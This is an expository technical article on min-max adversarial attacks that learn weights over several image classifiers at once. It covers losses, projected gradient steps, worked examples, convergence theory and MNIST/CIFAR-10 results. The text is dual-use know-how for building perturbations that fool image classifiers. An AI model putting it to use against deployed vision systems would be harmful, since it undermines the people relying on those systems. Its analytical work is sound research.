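# Min-max adversarial attacks that learn weights over several target models

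## One perturbation against several models

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that has been deliberately changed by a small amount to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns one model at a time. A min-max attack over several models looks for one change that fools all of them. During the attack, one half of the algorithm adjusts the change, and the other half shifts weight to the models that still give correct outputs. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, point out that choosing at random among several classifiers is a reasonable defence, since an attack built for one may do poorly on another. An attacker facing this defence wants a change that works whichever classifier is chosen.

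### Losses, limits and gradient steps

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input $x$. Its size must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Size is usually measured with a norm. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker sets a limit $\epsilon$ on one of these norms and must also keep $x+\delta$ a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The perturbations that meet both conditions form the allowed set $\mathcal{X}$.

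An attacker with white-box access knows a model's architecture and parameters (the numbers inside the network) and can compute how the output changes with each pixel. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers, or nothing at all, and may have to work on a surrogate model instead. The basic min-max attack assumes white-box access to every target model, meaning every model it is meant to fool. The attack can be untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

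To use gradients, the attacker needs an attack loss $F$, a number that falls as the model moves towards a wrong answer. A common choice is the margin loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It works on the logits $Z_j$, the raw class scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner wrote it for targeted attacks; *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, gives the untargeted form:

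$$F(\delta)=\max\Bigl(Z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq y}Z_j(x+\delta),\;-\kappa\Bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the true class, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin, the true class's score minus the highest other score. If those scores are 5 and 3, the margin is 2. A perturbation that changes them to 3 and 4 makes the margin −1, and the model misclassifies the input. The clipping level $\kappa$ stops the loss from falling below $-\kappa$. At $\kappa=0$ the loss stops falling as soon as the model errs, while at $\kappa=10$ it can keep falling until a wrong class leads by 10. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.

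Projected gradient descent (PGD) then lowers the loss in small steps. Each step moves $\delta$ against the gradient and returns it to the nearest allowed point:

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{X}}\bigl(\delta-\alpha\nabla F(\delta)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Under an L∞ limit of 0.05, a step that takes one pixel's change to 0.07 ends with that change cut back to 0.05. Many implementations use only the sign of the gradient. PGD can in principle get stuck, since the loss of a neural network has many local minima, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found this less serious than it sounds. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers.

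### Giving every model the same weight

With $K$ target models there are $K$ losses, and the simplest way to attack the models together is to average their losses or outputs and run a single-model attack on the average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced this kind of ensemble attack in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* to fool a model they could not inspect. They reasoned that an image that fools several known models is more likely to fool another. They took five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, held one out, and attacked the other four by averaging, with equal weights, the probabilities those four gave to the attacker's chosen label.

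The attack transferred better to a model outside the ensemble, which was its original purpose. The held-out model gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the 100 test images, depending on which model was held out, whereas images built on a single model received their chosen label from another model at most 4% of the time. Surprisingly, the attack did not always succeed on the four models inside the ensemble, although it had full access to them. Those models gave the chosen label to between 63% and 99% of the images. VGG-16 gave it to at least 97% whenever it was in the ensemble, and GoogLeNet to at most 77%. The same method aimed at one model alone had succeeded on that model every time, and with smaller changes to the image. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble attack sometimes fails because the averaged objective doesn't directly push any individual model towards the chosen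 label.

For example, suppose three models give the chosen label a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The average is 0.745, so the ensemble already predicts the wrong label, and the loss $-\log 0.745$ is only 0.29. The attack looks nearly finished even though it has not fooled the fourth model. Averaging the four models' losses instead gives 1.16, almost all of it from the fourth model.

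The weakness did not appear in the untargeted version of the experiment, where the images fooled all four models in the ensemble every time. The choice of weights matters when the goal is hard to reach with the size of change allowed. If a change of that size can fool every model, equal weights may be enough.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe three ways to average over several models. The attacker can average the models' probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did, average their logits and compute one loss from the result, or compute a loss for each model and average the losses. Each method uses weights $w_i$ that are non-negative and sum to one. Dong and colleagues compared the three on 1,000 ImageNet images with equal weights and an L∞ limit of 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They built each perturbation on three models and tested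 it on a fourth. The table gives the share of images that fooled the fourth model under their strongest attack, a variant of PGD that accumulates gradients from earlier steps.

| Held-out model | Average of logits | Average of probabilities | Average of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
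| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Averaging logits worked best on every held-out model. On the models inside the ensemble the three methods were much closer, and in one of the four groupings averaging probabilities did slightly better than averaging logits. Whether averaging losses beats averaging probabilities seems to depend on the task. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest held at the NIPS 2017 conference, found that it did for targeted attacks. The report also explains that, by Jensen's inequality, the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the averaged probabilities (1.16 against 0.29 in the calculation above), so an attack that lowers the average loss also lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged probabilities. Another advantage of averaging losses is that each model has its own term in the formula, whereas averaging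 probabilities combines the models inside a single logarithm.

This leaves open how to choose the weights. In the same contest, Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks with weights they set by hand in advance, which the attack did not adjust for each image. Their untargeted entry gave seven models equal weight and an eighth a quarter as much. For perturbations smaller than 8 on the 255-point pixel scale, their targeted entry gave two models weights of one third and two thirds. For larger perturbations, it used another fixed set of weights over five models.

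### Minimising the largest loss

An attacker who needs every model to fail should measure the all-model success rate, which is the share of inputs on which one perturbation fools every target model. This rate can't exceed the success rate on the hardest model to fool, and it can be much lower than the average of the separate rates. For example, if an attack fools each of two models on 80% of inputs, the all-model rate can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how much the two sets of inputs overlap.

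Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, use this measure, and they replace the fixed weights with a second optimisation. Let $F_i(\delta)$ be the attack loss of model $i$, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the probability simplex, the set of all weight lists that are non-negative and sum to one. The problem is

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{X}}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iF_i(\delta)$$

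The equal-weight attack on losses is the special case in which $w_i$ stays at $1/K$ and the maximisation disappears.

The inner maximum has a simple answer. For a given $\delta$ the losses are just $K$ numbers, and a weighted average of numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. Putting weight 1 on the largest and 0 on the rest reaches that bound. The problem is therefore the same as

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{X}}\;\max_{i}\;F_i(\delta)$$

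and the attacker is minimising the loss of whichever model is currently hardest to fool. A third way to write it, the epigraph form, introduces an extra variable $t$ as a common ceiling:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{X},\,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad F_i(\delta)\le t\;\text{ for every }i$$

Suppose each loss is negative exactly when its model answers wrongly. Then the smallest possible ceiling on the losses is negative exactly when some allowed perturbation fools all $K$ models. A negative average loss doesn't guarantee this, since one very negative loss can outweigh several positive ones. Perdomo and Singer likewise write that attacks on the average of several classifiers may be "arbitrarily ineffective".

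Weights are still useful even if the inner solution always puts all the weight on one model. The hardest model can change from one step to the next, so an attack that targets only the hardest model at each step jumps back and forth between models. Wang and colleagues report that this makes the procedure unstable, and they add a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality.

Papers differ over signs. Many define the loss as the model's own error, which the attacker wants to raise. Writing $J_i=-F_i$ for that error turns the problem into

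$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{X}}\;\min_{w\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iJ_i(\delta)$$

which has the same solutions, with the optimal value negated. Perdomo and Singer use this convention, though their attacker picks a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a single one. Neither version should be confused with adversarial training, the defence that Mądry and colleagues express as a min-max problem of its own. There the minimisation runs over the parameters of the network and the maximisation over perturbations. In the attack the parameters never change.

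### A worked example with two models

Take a perturbation with two components, $a$ and $b$, both non-negative, and let the size limit be $a+b\le 1$. The attack losses are

$$F_1=1-4a,\qquad F_2=0.5-b$$

and a model answers wrongly when its loss is negative. Each component affects one model only, so the two models compete for a shared budget. Model 1 starts further from error, but its loss falls four times as fast.

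With equal weights, the objective is $0.75-2a-0.5b$. A unit of budget lowers it by 2 if used on $a$ and by 0.5 if used on $b$, so the attack puts the whole budget into $a$ and ends at (1, 0). At that point, model 1's loss is −3, far lower than needed, and model 2's loss is still its original 0.5.

The min-max attack instead minimizes the larger of the two losses. Leaving part of the budget unused would not help, so $b=1-a$ and the second loss becomes $a-0.5$. As $a$ grows, the first loss falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when $1-4a=a-0.5$, which gives $a=0.3$ and $b=0.7$. Both losses are then −0.2, and both models answer wrongly.

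| Perturbation | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | Loss at weights (0.5, 0.5) | Loss at weights (0.2, 0.8) | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | neither |
| (1, 0) | −3 | 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.2 | model 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.2 | model 2 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | both |

The weights for this solution are (0.2, 0.8). With them, a unit of budget lowers the total equally on either component, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. The perturbation and the weights form a saddle point, where neither can be improved while the other is fixed. At the perturbation (0.3, 0.7), the losses are equal, so changing the weights can't raise the total. At the weights (0.2, 0.8), the total is $0.6-0.8(a+b)$, which no allowed perturbation can bring below −0.2.

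No fixed weights single out the perturbation that min-max finds, so the attacker can't just discover the weights (0.2, 0.8) and run an ordinary fixed-weight attack. With those weights, the last formula depends on $a+b$ alone, so every point on the line $a+b=1$ ties for the minimum, including the two corners that fool a single model. Other fixed weights do worse because they send the attack to one of those corners, (1, 0) if model 1 has more than 0.2 of the weight and (0, 1) if it has less. The tie comes from the straight-line losses, and with strictly convex losses the saddle weights would pick out one point. Even so, good final weights do not in general determine the attack, and how the weights and the perturbation respond to each other during the optimization can matter too.

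The example also overstates the advantage of min-max. Equal weights fail in it because the loss of model 1 keeps falling long after model 1 has given a wrong answer. Clipping both losses at zero prevents this. The equal-weight total then reaches its minimum of zero wherever $a\ge 0.25$ and $b\ge 0.5$, and every such point fools both models, except on the edges of that region, where an unclipped loss is exactly zero. Perdomo and Singer prove a more general result for linear classifiers. If each loss is zero once its classifier errs, PGD on a fixed weighted sum gets as close as desired to the minimum, which is zero whenever some allowed perturbation fools every classifier.

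Lowering the floor gradually brings the failure back. With both losses clipped at $-\kappa$, equal weights still fool both models in the example for any $\kappa$ below 1. At $\kappa=2$ the attack stops at (0.75, 0.25), where model 2 has a loss of 0.25 and answers correctly. Wang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 50 in their experiments. A floor of $-50$ is low on the scale of logits, so an equal-weight attack can keep lowering the loss of a model far past the point of fooling it. Some of the advantage they measure for learned weights may come from that choice of $\kappa$.

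## The alternating gradient attack, step by step

Wang and colleagues search for the perturbation and the weights together, using an algorithm they call alternating projected gradient descent-ascent (APGDA). Each iteration takes one gradient step on the perturbation and then one on the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had already described the algorithm under the name APGD in a preprint, *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*. It can also search for one perturbation that works on several images, or under several transformations of one image, with a weight for each image or transformation instead of each model.

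### Why the weights need a penalty

An attack that follows only the hardest model at each step can get stuck jumping between models. Suppose the perturbation is a single number $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and two models have the losses $10\delta$ and $-10\delta$. Lowering one loss raises the other, and the larger of the two is smallest at $\delta=0$. If the attack starts at $\delta=0.03$ with step size $\alpha=0.01$, model 1 has the larger loss, with gradient 10, so the first step moves $\delta$ down by 0.1 to −0.07. Model 2 now has the larger loss, so the next step moves $\delta$ back up to 0.03, and the two moves repeat forever. A smaller $\alpha$ shortens the jumps but doesn't end them, because the gradient doesn't shrink as $\delta$ approaches zero.

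With the penalty that Wang and colleagues add, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{X}}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iF_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Bigl\|w-\frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}\Bigr\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf{1}/K$ is the list of equal weights and $\gamma$ is the regularisation strength. At $\gamma=0$ this is the original min-max problem. As $\gamma$ grows, the best weights approach $\mathbf{1}/K$ and the attack approaches the equal-weight attack.

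With $\gamma=4$, the best weights in the example differ by $5\delta$, so at $\delta=0.03$ they are 0.575 and 0.425. The two gradients nearly cancel, leaving a weighted gradient of 1.5, so the step moves $\delta$ only to 0.015. Every later step halves $\delta$ again. In general, if the list of losses changes by a distance $d$, the best weights move by at most $d/\gamma$, so a small change in the perturbation can no longer shift all the weight from one model to another.

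### One iteration

The first half of iteration $t$ keeps the weights fixed and takes a PGD step on the weighted sum of losses:

$$\delta^{(t)}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{X}}\Bigl(\delta^{(t-1)}-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i^{(t-1)}\nabla F_i(\delta^{(t-1)})\Bigr)$$

The penalty doesn't depend on $\delta$, so it doesn't affect this step. As before, the projection under an L∞ limit clips each pixel's change. Under an L2 limit, it divides all the changes by the same factor and clips them to the valid range, choosing the factor so that the result has length $\epsilon$. Under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, it moves every change towards zero by the same amount and then clips.

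Under an L0 limit, the projection keeps the $\epsilon$ changes whose removal would add the most distance from the gradient step's result, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the gradient step would change one pixel by 0.5 and another by 0.4, but the first has room for a change of only 0.1, while the second has room for its full change. Under the formula in the Wang and colleagues supplement, the first change scores 0.3 and the second 0.4, so the second has priority.

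The second half of the iteration keeps the new perturbation fixed and updates the weights. It computes the $K$ losses, takes a gradient ascent step of size $\beta$, and projects the result onto the probability simplex:

$$b_i=w_i^{(t-1)}+\beta\Bigl(F_i(\delta^{(t)})-\gamma\bigl(w_i^{(t-1)}-\tfrac1K\bigr)\Bigr),\qquad w_i^{(t)}=\max(0,\;b_i-\mu)$$

The threshold $\mu$ makes the new weights sum to one. It always lies between $\min_i b_i-1/K$ and $\max_i b_i-1/K$, so bisection can find it by repeatedly halving that interval.

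For example, take three models with losses (3, 1, −1), equal starting weights and $\beta=0.1$. The penalty has zero gradient at equal weights, so the ascent step adds a tenth of each loss and gives $b=(0.633, 0.433, 0.233)$. These numbers sum to 1.3, so subtracting $\mu=0.1$ from each brings the sum back to 1 and gives the new weights (0.533, 0.333, 0.133). The table continues the calculation with the losses held fixed.

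| Weight step | With $\gamma=4$ | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| 1 | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) |
| 2 | (0.653, 0.333, 0.013) | (0.700, 0.300, 0) |
| 3 | (0.696, 0.304, 0) | (0.800, 0.200, 0) |
| 4 | (0.718, 0.282, 0) | (0.900, 0.100, 0) |
| 5 | (0.731, 0.269, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Limit | (0.750, 0.250, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

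Small weight steps slow down the shift of all the weight to a single model, but without the penalty they don't stop it. Larger losses make it happen sooner. At ten times these losses, the first step alone would put all the weight on the first model.

A model whose weight falls to zero has no effect on the next perturbation step, but its weight can become positive again. If the third model's loss rises from −1 to 2 after step 3 of the $\gamma=4$ column, its weight goes from 0 to 0.133 in one step. A multiplicative update, which scales each weight by a factor that depends on the model's loss, would keep a zero weight at zero.

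### The exact weights for fixed losses

The limits in the table have a formula. For fixed losses, completing the square turns the penalised objective into

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Bigl\|w-\Bigl(\frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}+\frac{F}{\gamma}\Bigr)\Bigr\|_2^2+\text{a term without } w$$

where $F$ is the list of losses. Maximising this over the simplex means finding the nearest point of the simplex to $\mathbf{1}/K+F/\gamma$, so

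$$w^*=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{P}}\Bigl(\frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}+\frac{F}{\gamma}\Bigr)$$

For losses (3, 1, −1) and $\gamma=4$, the point to project is (1.083, 0.583, 0.083). The threshold is $\mu=1/3$, which sets the third model's weight to zero and gives the weights (0.75, 0.25, 0). At $\gamma=20$ all three models keep some weight, and the weights are (0.433, 0.333, 0.233).

If two models both have positive weight, their weights differ by the difference in their losses divided by $\gamma$. All the weight goes to one model when its loss exceeds the next largest by at least $\gamma$. Here that gap is 2, so the solution is (1, 0, 0) for every $\gamma\le 2$.

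The formula also shows how the step size $\beta$ affects the weights. Before projection, the ascent step gives $(1-\beta\gamma)$ times the old weights plus $\beta\gamma$ times the point $\mathbf{1}/K+F/\gamma$. If $\beta=1/\gamma$, the old weights disappear and one step gives the exact solution. In one of their main experiments, Wang and colleagues use $\beta=1/50$ and $\gamma=3$, so $\beta\gamma$ is 0.06 and the weights retain much information from earlier iterations.

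The penalty makes the attack steadier, but it also moves the solution. In the earlier example, with losses $1-4a$ and $0.5-b$ and the budget $a+b\le1$, the min-max attack without a penalty ended at (0.3, 0.7) and fooled both models. With the penalty, the solution is $a=0.3+0.12\gamma$ and $b=0.7-0.12\gamma$, for $\gamma$ up to about 5.8. Model 2's loss is then $-0.2+0.12\gamma$, which is negative only if $\gamma$ is below 1.67. At $\gamma=3$ the solution is (0.66, 0.34), and model 2 still answers correctly.

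Putting all the weight on the largest loss gives a penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}(1-\frac1K)$, so the maximised objective is at most this far below the largest loss. With four models and $\gamma=3$, the limit is 1.125. If the attack brings the maximised objective below −1.125, it has fooled all four models.

### Losses on different scales

The effect of these values depends on the size of the losses. If the three losses were (30, 10, −10), $\gamma=4$ would put all the weight on the first model, and restoring (0.75, 0.25, 0) would require $\gamma=40$. When every loss grows by a factor of $s$, the attacker can reproduce the original attack exactly by dividing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by $s$ and multiplying $\gamma$ by $s$.

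No such adjustment helps when the models differ in scale. Multiplying all of one network's logits by five preserves their order, and therefore its predictions, but makes the margin five times as large. If this happens to the second model in the example, its loss goes from 1 to 5, and at $\gamma=4$ the exact weights change from (0.75, 0.25, 0) to (0.25, 0.75, 0). The model's weight triples and its gradient becomes five times as large, so its influence on the perturbation step grows fifteenfold.

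An equal-weight attack on the losses has a milder form of the same problem, because the larger gradient alone would multiply the model's influence by five. In both attacks, the scale affects which perturbation the attack finds, but not whether some allowed perturbation fools every model, because scaling leaves the sign of each loss unchanged.

The scale of the logits also affects what the weights mean. Wang and colleagues treat a model's learned weight as a measure of how hard that model is to attack. This is reasonable if the models' logits have similar scales. Otherwise, a large weight may only mean that the model produces large logits.

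The attacker could normalise the losses, for instance by dividing each model's margin by its margin on the unperturbed image. Every loss would then start at 1 and reach 0 when the model is about to misclassify the image, whatever the scale of the logits. The same $\gamma$ would also mean the same thing from one image to the next. But a model that barely classifies the original image correctly has a margin close to zero, and dividing by it can make the loss enormous. The normalised loss also doesn't measure difficulty directly, because two models that have both lost half their margin may need very different amounts of further change to the image before they misclassify it.

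Dividing the margin by the size of its gradient comes closer to measuring difficulty. This gives a rough estimate of how much further the perturbation must go, and multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change it. But the estimate can be erratic because the gradient changes from step to step. With either method, the attacker would have to choose $\gamma$ and the clipping level $\kappa$ again on the new scale.

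Wang and colleagues don't combine learned weights with normalised losses. In their closest experiment, a rival method clips each loss at 40 instead of 50, but a tighter clip doesn't put the losses on a common scale.

### Settings and cost

APGDA has two parameters that ordinary PGD lacks, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wang and colleagues advise keeping the $\alpha$ of standard PGD, setting $\beta$ to about $1/T$ for an attack of $T$ iterations, and choosing $\gamma$ between 0 and 10. With $\beta=1/T$, and ignoring the penalty and the projection, the difference between two models' weights changes over the whole attack by about the average difference between their losses. An average difference of one logit is then enough to move two models from equal weights to all the weight on one. The advice therefore depends on losses being roughly the size of those in their experiments.

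The table gives the supplement's settings for attacks on four models, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The attacks ran for 50 iterations.

| Norm | MNIST: $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ | CIFAR-10: $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1, 1/100, 7 | 1, 1/150, 1 |
| L1 | 1/4, 1/100, 5 | 1/4, 1/100, 5 |
| L2 | 1/10, 1/100, 3 | 1/8, 1/100, 3 |
| L∞ | 1/4, 1/50, 3 | 1/5, 1/50, 6 |

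Wang and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 in the MNIST experiment. The attack did best near 4. It did worse at small values because convergence was unstable, and at large values because the weights were pulled too strongly towards equality. They write that they used 4 for the main MNIST results, but the values they list for those results are 7, 5, 3 and 3. They say the method is not very sensitive to the three settings and that they did not tune them finely.

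The attack takes 1.31 times as long as equal-weight PGD. The difference is small because both attacks spend most of their time computing a gradient through each of the $K$ networks. The weight step needs only the losses at the new perturbation, which the next iteration computes anyway, so a careful implementation might save some of the extra time. Given equal time, equal-weight PGD would run about 65 iterations for every 50 of APGDA.

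### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues state a convergence theorem for APGDA. It assumes that the allowed set is convex and compact (closed and bounded) and that the gradient of each attack loss is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance that $\delta$ moves. According to the theorem, if $\alpha\le 1/L$ and $\beta<1/\gamma$, the iterates converge at rate $O(1/T)$ to a first-order stationary point of the penalised problem. At such a point, no small allowed change in $\delta$ lowers the objective to first order, and no small allowed change in $w$ raises it.

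Most attacks on neural networks don't meet the first assumption. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the larger of its input and zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient of the whole network can jump too, and no finite $L$ exists. The margin loss adds more jumps where the highest-scoring wrong class changes and where the clip at $-\kappa$ begins. The L0 set also fails the convexity assumption, because averaging two perturbations that each change a different pixel gives a perturbation that changes two pixels.

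A stationary point need not be a successful attack, even where the theorem applies. The two-model example with $\gamma=3$ has smooth losses and a convex allowed set. Its solution at (0.66, 0.34) is stationary but fools only model 1, while (0.3, 0.7) would fool both.

The losses $10\delta$ and $-10\delta$ also show a problem with the condition on $\alpha$. Their gradients are constant, so $L=1$ is a valid bound and the theorem allows $\alpha=1$. Suppose the attack uses this $\alpha$ with $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=5$, which satisfies $\beta<1/\gamma$, and starts at $\delta=0.1$ with equal weights. The first iteration leaves $\delta$ unchanged and raises model 1's weight to 0.6. The second moves $\delta$ to −1 and all the weight to model 2, and the third moves $\delta$ to 1 and all the weight to model 1. The attack then alternates between these two states, although the only stationary point is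 $\delta=0$ with equal weights, so the theorem as stated can't be right. With $\alpha=0.1$ and everything else the same, the attack does converge.

The condition leaves out how strongly the perturbation affects the weights. When a small change in $\delta$ changes the losses a lot, the best weights change a lot too, and a large step on $\delta$ overshoots. The proof relies on a general theorem about alternating methods, and a longer version of that theorem takes this into account. *Hybrid Block Successive Approximation for One-Sided Non-Convex Min-Max Problems* (Lu, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2019) requires a smaller step on the minimising variable when the coupling between the variables is strong or the penalty is weak. Its $O(1/T)$ rate applies to the square of the distance from stationarity, so the bound requires a hundred times as many iterations to reduce that distance tenfold.

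### Step sizes in later theory

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, analyse a method close to APGDA. Unlike APGDA, it updates both variables at the same time and leaves the minimising variable, here $\delta$, unconstrained. Let $\ell$ bound how fast the gradient of the whole objective changes in $\delta$ and $w$ together, and let $q=\ell/\gamma$ be the condition number. Lin and colleagues require $\beta$ of order $1/\ell$ and $\alpha$ of order $1/(q^2\ell)$, so the weight step must be larger than the perturbation step by a factor of order $q^2$. The perturbation step has to be small because the best weights can move up to $q$ times as far as $\delta$ does, and single ascent steps must be able to follow them.

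*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024), a later and longer analysis, gives explicit constants. The table applies the three sets of conditions to the losses $10\delta$ and $-10\delta$ with $\gamma=5$. The last row is only a guide because $\delta$ is bounded in this example.

| Conditions from | Perturbation step $\alpha$ | Weight step $\beta$ |
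|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | any value | below 1/5 |
| Lu and colleagues | below about 1/3,240 | below 1/180 |
| Lin and colleagues | about 1/5,160 | about 1/17 |

The stricter conditions are very conservative here. With $\beta=0.1$, a direct calculation shows that the updates converge for any $\alpha$ below 0.15 if they start close enough to the solution. The experiments of Wang and colleagues don't come close to meeting the stricter conditions. Their perturbation steps were 10 to 150 times larger than their weight steps, whereas Lin and colleagues require the weight step to be larger. So neither analysis explains APGDA's good results in practice.

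Also, Lin and colleagues show only that the method visits a nearly stationary perturbation at some iteration, not that the final iterate converges. The weights may still be changing a great deal at that iteration. This weaker guarantee matters less to an attacker than to someone training a model, because the attacker can check every perturbation along the way and keep any that fools all the models.

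The penalty also improves these guarantees. With it, reaching a tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $q^2/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations. Without it, the bound is of order $1/\varepsilon^6$, because the best weights can differ greatly between two nearly identical perturbations. Wang and colleagues cite this work to say that single-loop methods like theirs, which never stop to solve the inner problem fully, are nearly optimal. That is right for the dependence on $\varepsilon$, but not for the dependence on the condition number $q$, where the known lower bound grows only as $\sqrt q$ rather than $q^2$. Lin and colleagues say they do not claim optimality.

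The 2024 analysis also covers some losses with kinks, motivated in part by ReLU networks. For these losses, the bound rises to roughly $1/\varepsilon^6$ even with the penalty. The analysis still requires each loss to be weakly convex in $\delta$, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of $\|\delta\|^2$ makes the loss convex. That allows kinks that point down, as in $|x|$, but not kinks that point up, as in $-|x|$. The margin loss subtracts the highest wrong score, so it has upward kinks wherever two wrong classes tie for that score. This extension therefore doesn't cover the usual attack on a ReLU network either.

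Close to a solution, a smaller ratio between the steps, of order $q$, is enough, according to an earlier result that Lin and colleagues describe. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) proves that no fixed ratio of smaller order than $q^2$ can guarantee convergence from an arbitrary start, even with alternating updates and exact gradients. The proof assumes that the inner problem satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, under which a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value. The penalised weight problem is strongly concave, which is a stronger condition, so a smaller ratio might still be enough for APGDA.

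Other methods could remove the need for a fixed penalty. Lu and colleagues shrink the penalty gradually and take smaller and smaller steps on the minimising variable. For objectives that are linear in the maximising variable, as the unpenalised attack is in $w$, they prove a slower rate of order $\log T/\sqrt T$. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) addresses the case $\gamma=0$ directly. The best earlier bounds for this case, of order $1/\varepsilon^3$ up to logarithmic factors, came from methods that solve a series of auxiliary problems in inner loops. If either approach worked on real attack losses, the attacker would no longer have to accept a bias towards equal weights to get stability.

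## Learned against fixed weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared APGDA with equal-weight PGD on two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, but its main ensemble results were already in the September 2019 preprint.

### The ensembles and their success rates

Four classifiers, labelled A to D, were trained on each dataset. Model A is a fully connected network with three hidden layers, B consists almost entirely of convolutional layers, C is LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and D is a larger version of LeNet. On unperturbed images, all four are at least 98% accurate on MNIST, but A to D are only 55%, 84%, 65% and 75% accurate on CIFAR-10. A second CIFAR-10 ensemble keeps model A and adds three larger networks, VGG16 (E), ResNet50 (F) and GoogLeNet (H), which are 88% to 91% accurate on unperturbed images.

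The attacks were untargeted and ran for 50 iterations on the margin loss with $\kappa=50$. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The table gives the all-model success rates.

| Ensemble | Norm and limit | Equal weights | Min-max | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: A, B, C, D | L0, 30 | 84.03% | 91.97% | 7.94 |
| | L1, 20 | 69.31% | 89.16% | 19.85 |
| | L2, 3.0 | 69.12% | 95.31% | 26.19 |
| | L∞, 0.2 | 48.17% | 90.16% | 41.99 |
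| CIFAR-10: A, B, C, D | L0, 50 | 65.16% | 71.44% | 6.28 |
| | L1, 30 | 59.74% | 78.65% | 18.91 |
| | L2, 2.0 | 69.55% | 83.95% | 14.40 |
| | L∞, 0.05 | 73.29% | 84.36% | 11.07 |
| CIFAR-10: A, E, F, H | L0, 70 | 66.56% | 73.83% | 7.27 |
| | L1, 30 | 66.23% | 83.13% | 16.90 |
| | L2, 1.5 | 76.41% | 84.99% | 8.58 |
| | L∞, 0.03 | 70.54% | 81.17% | 10.63 |

Min-max did better in all twelve comparisons. The paper reports the gains as relative lifts, which look larger than the differences in percentage points. For example, the rise from 48.17% to 90.16% is a lift of 87.17% but a gain of 42 percentage points. On MNIST the average lift is 40.79% and the average gain is 24 points.

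For CIFAR-10, the paper states an average lift of 17.48%, but the lifts in its table for models A to D average 19.27%. The stated figure is the mean of 19.27% and 15.69%, the average lift for a second ensemble in the supplement by Wang and colleagues. In percentage points, the average gains are 12.7 for the first ensemble and 10.8 for the second.

The CIFAR-10 success rates also count images that a model misclassified before the attack. The preprint defines a model's success rate as one minus its accuracy on the perturbed images, and the average success rates in the 2021 paper fit this definition. This hardly matters on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 model A misclassifies 45% of the unperturbed images. The effect on the all-model rate is smaller because model B misclassifies only 16% of them, so all four models can be wrong on at most 16% before the attack. These images raise the rates of both attacks,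 so they don't explain the gap between the two.

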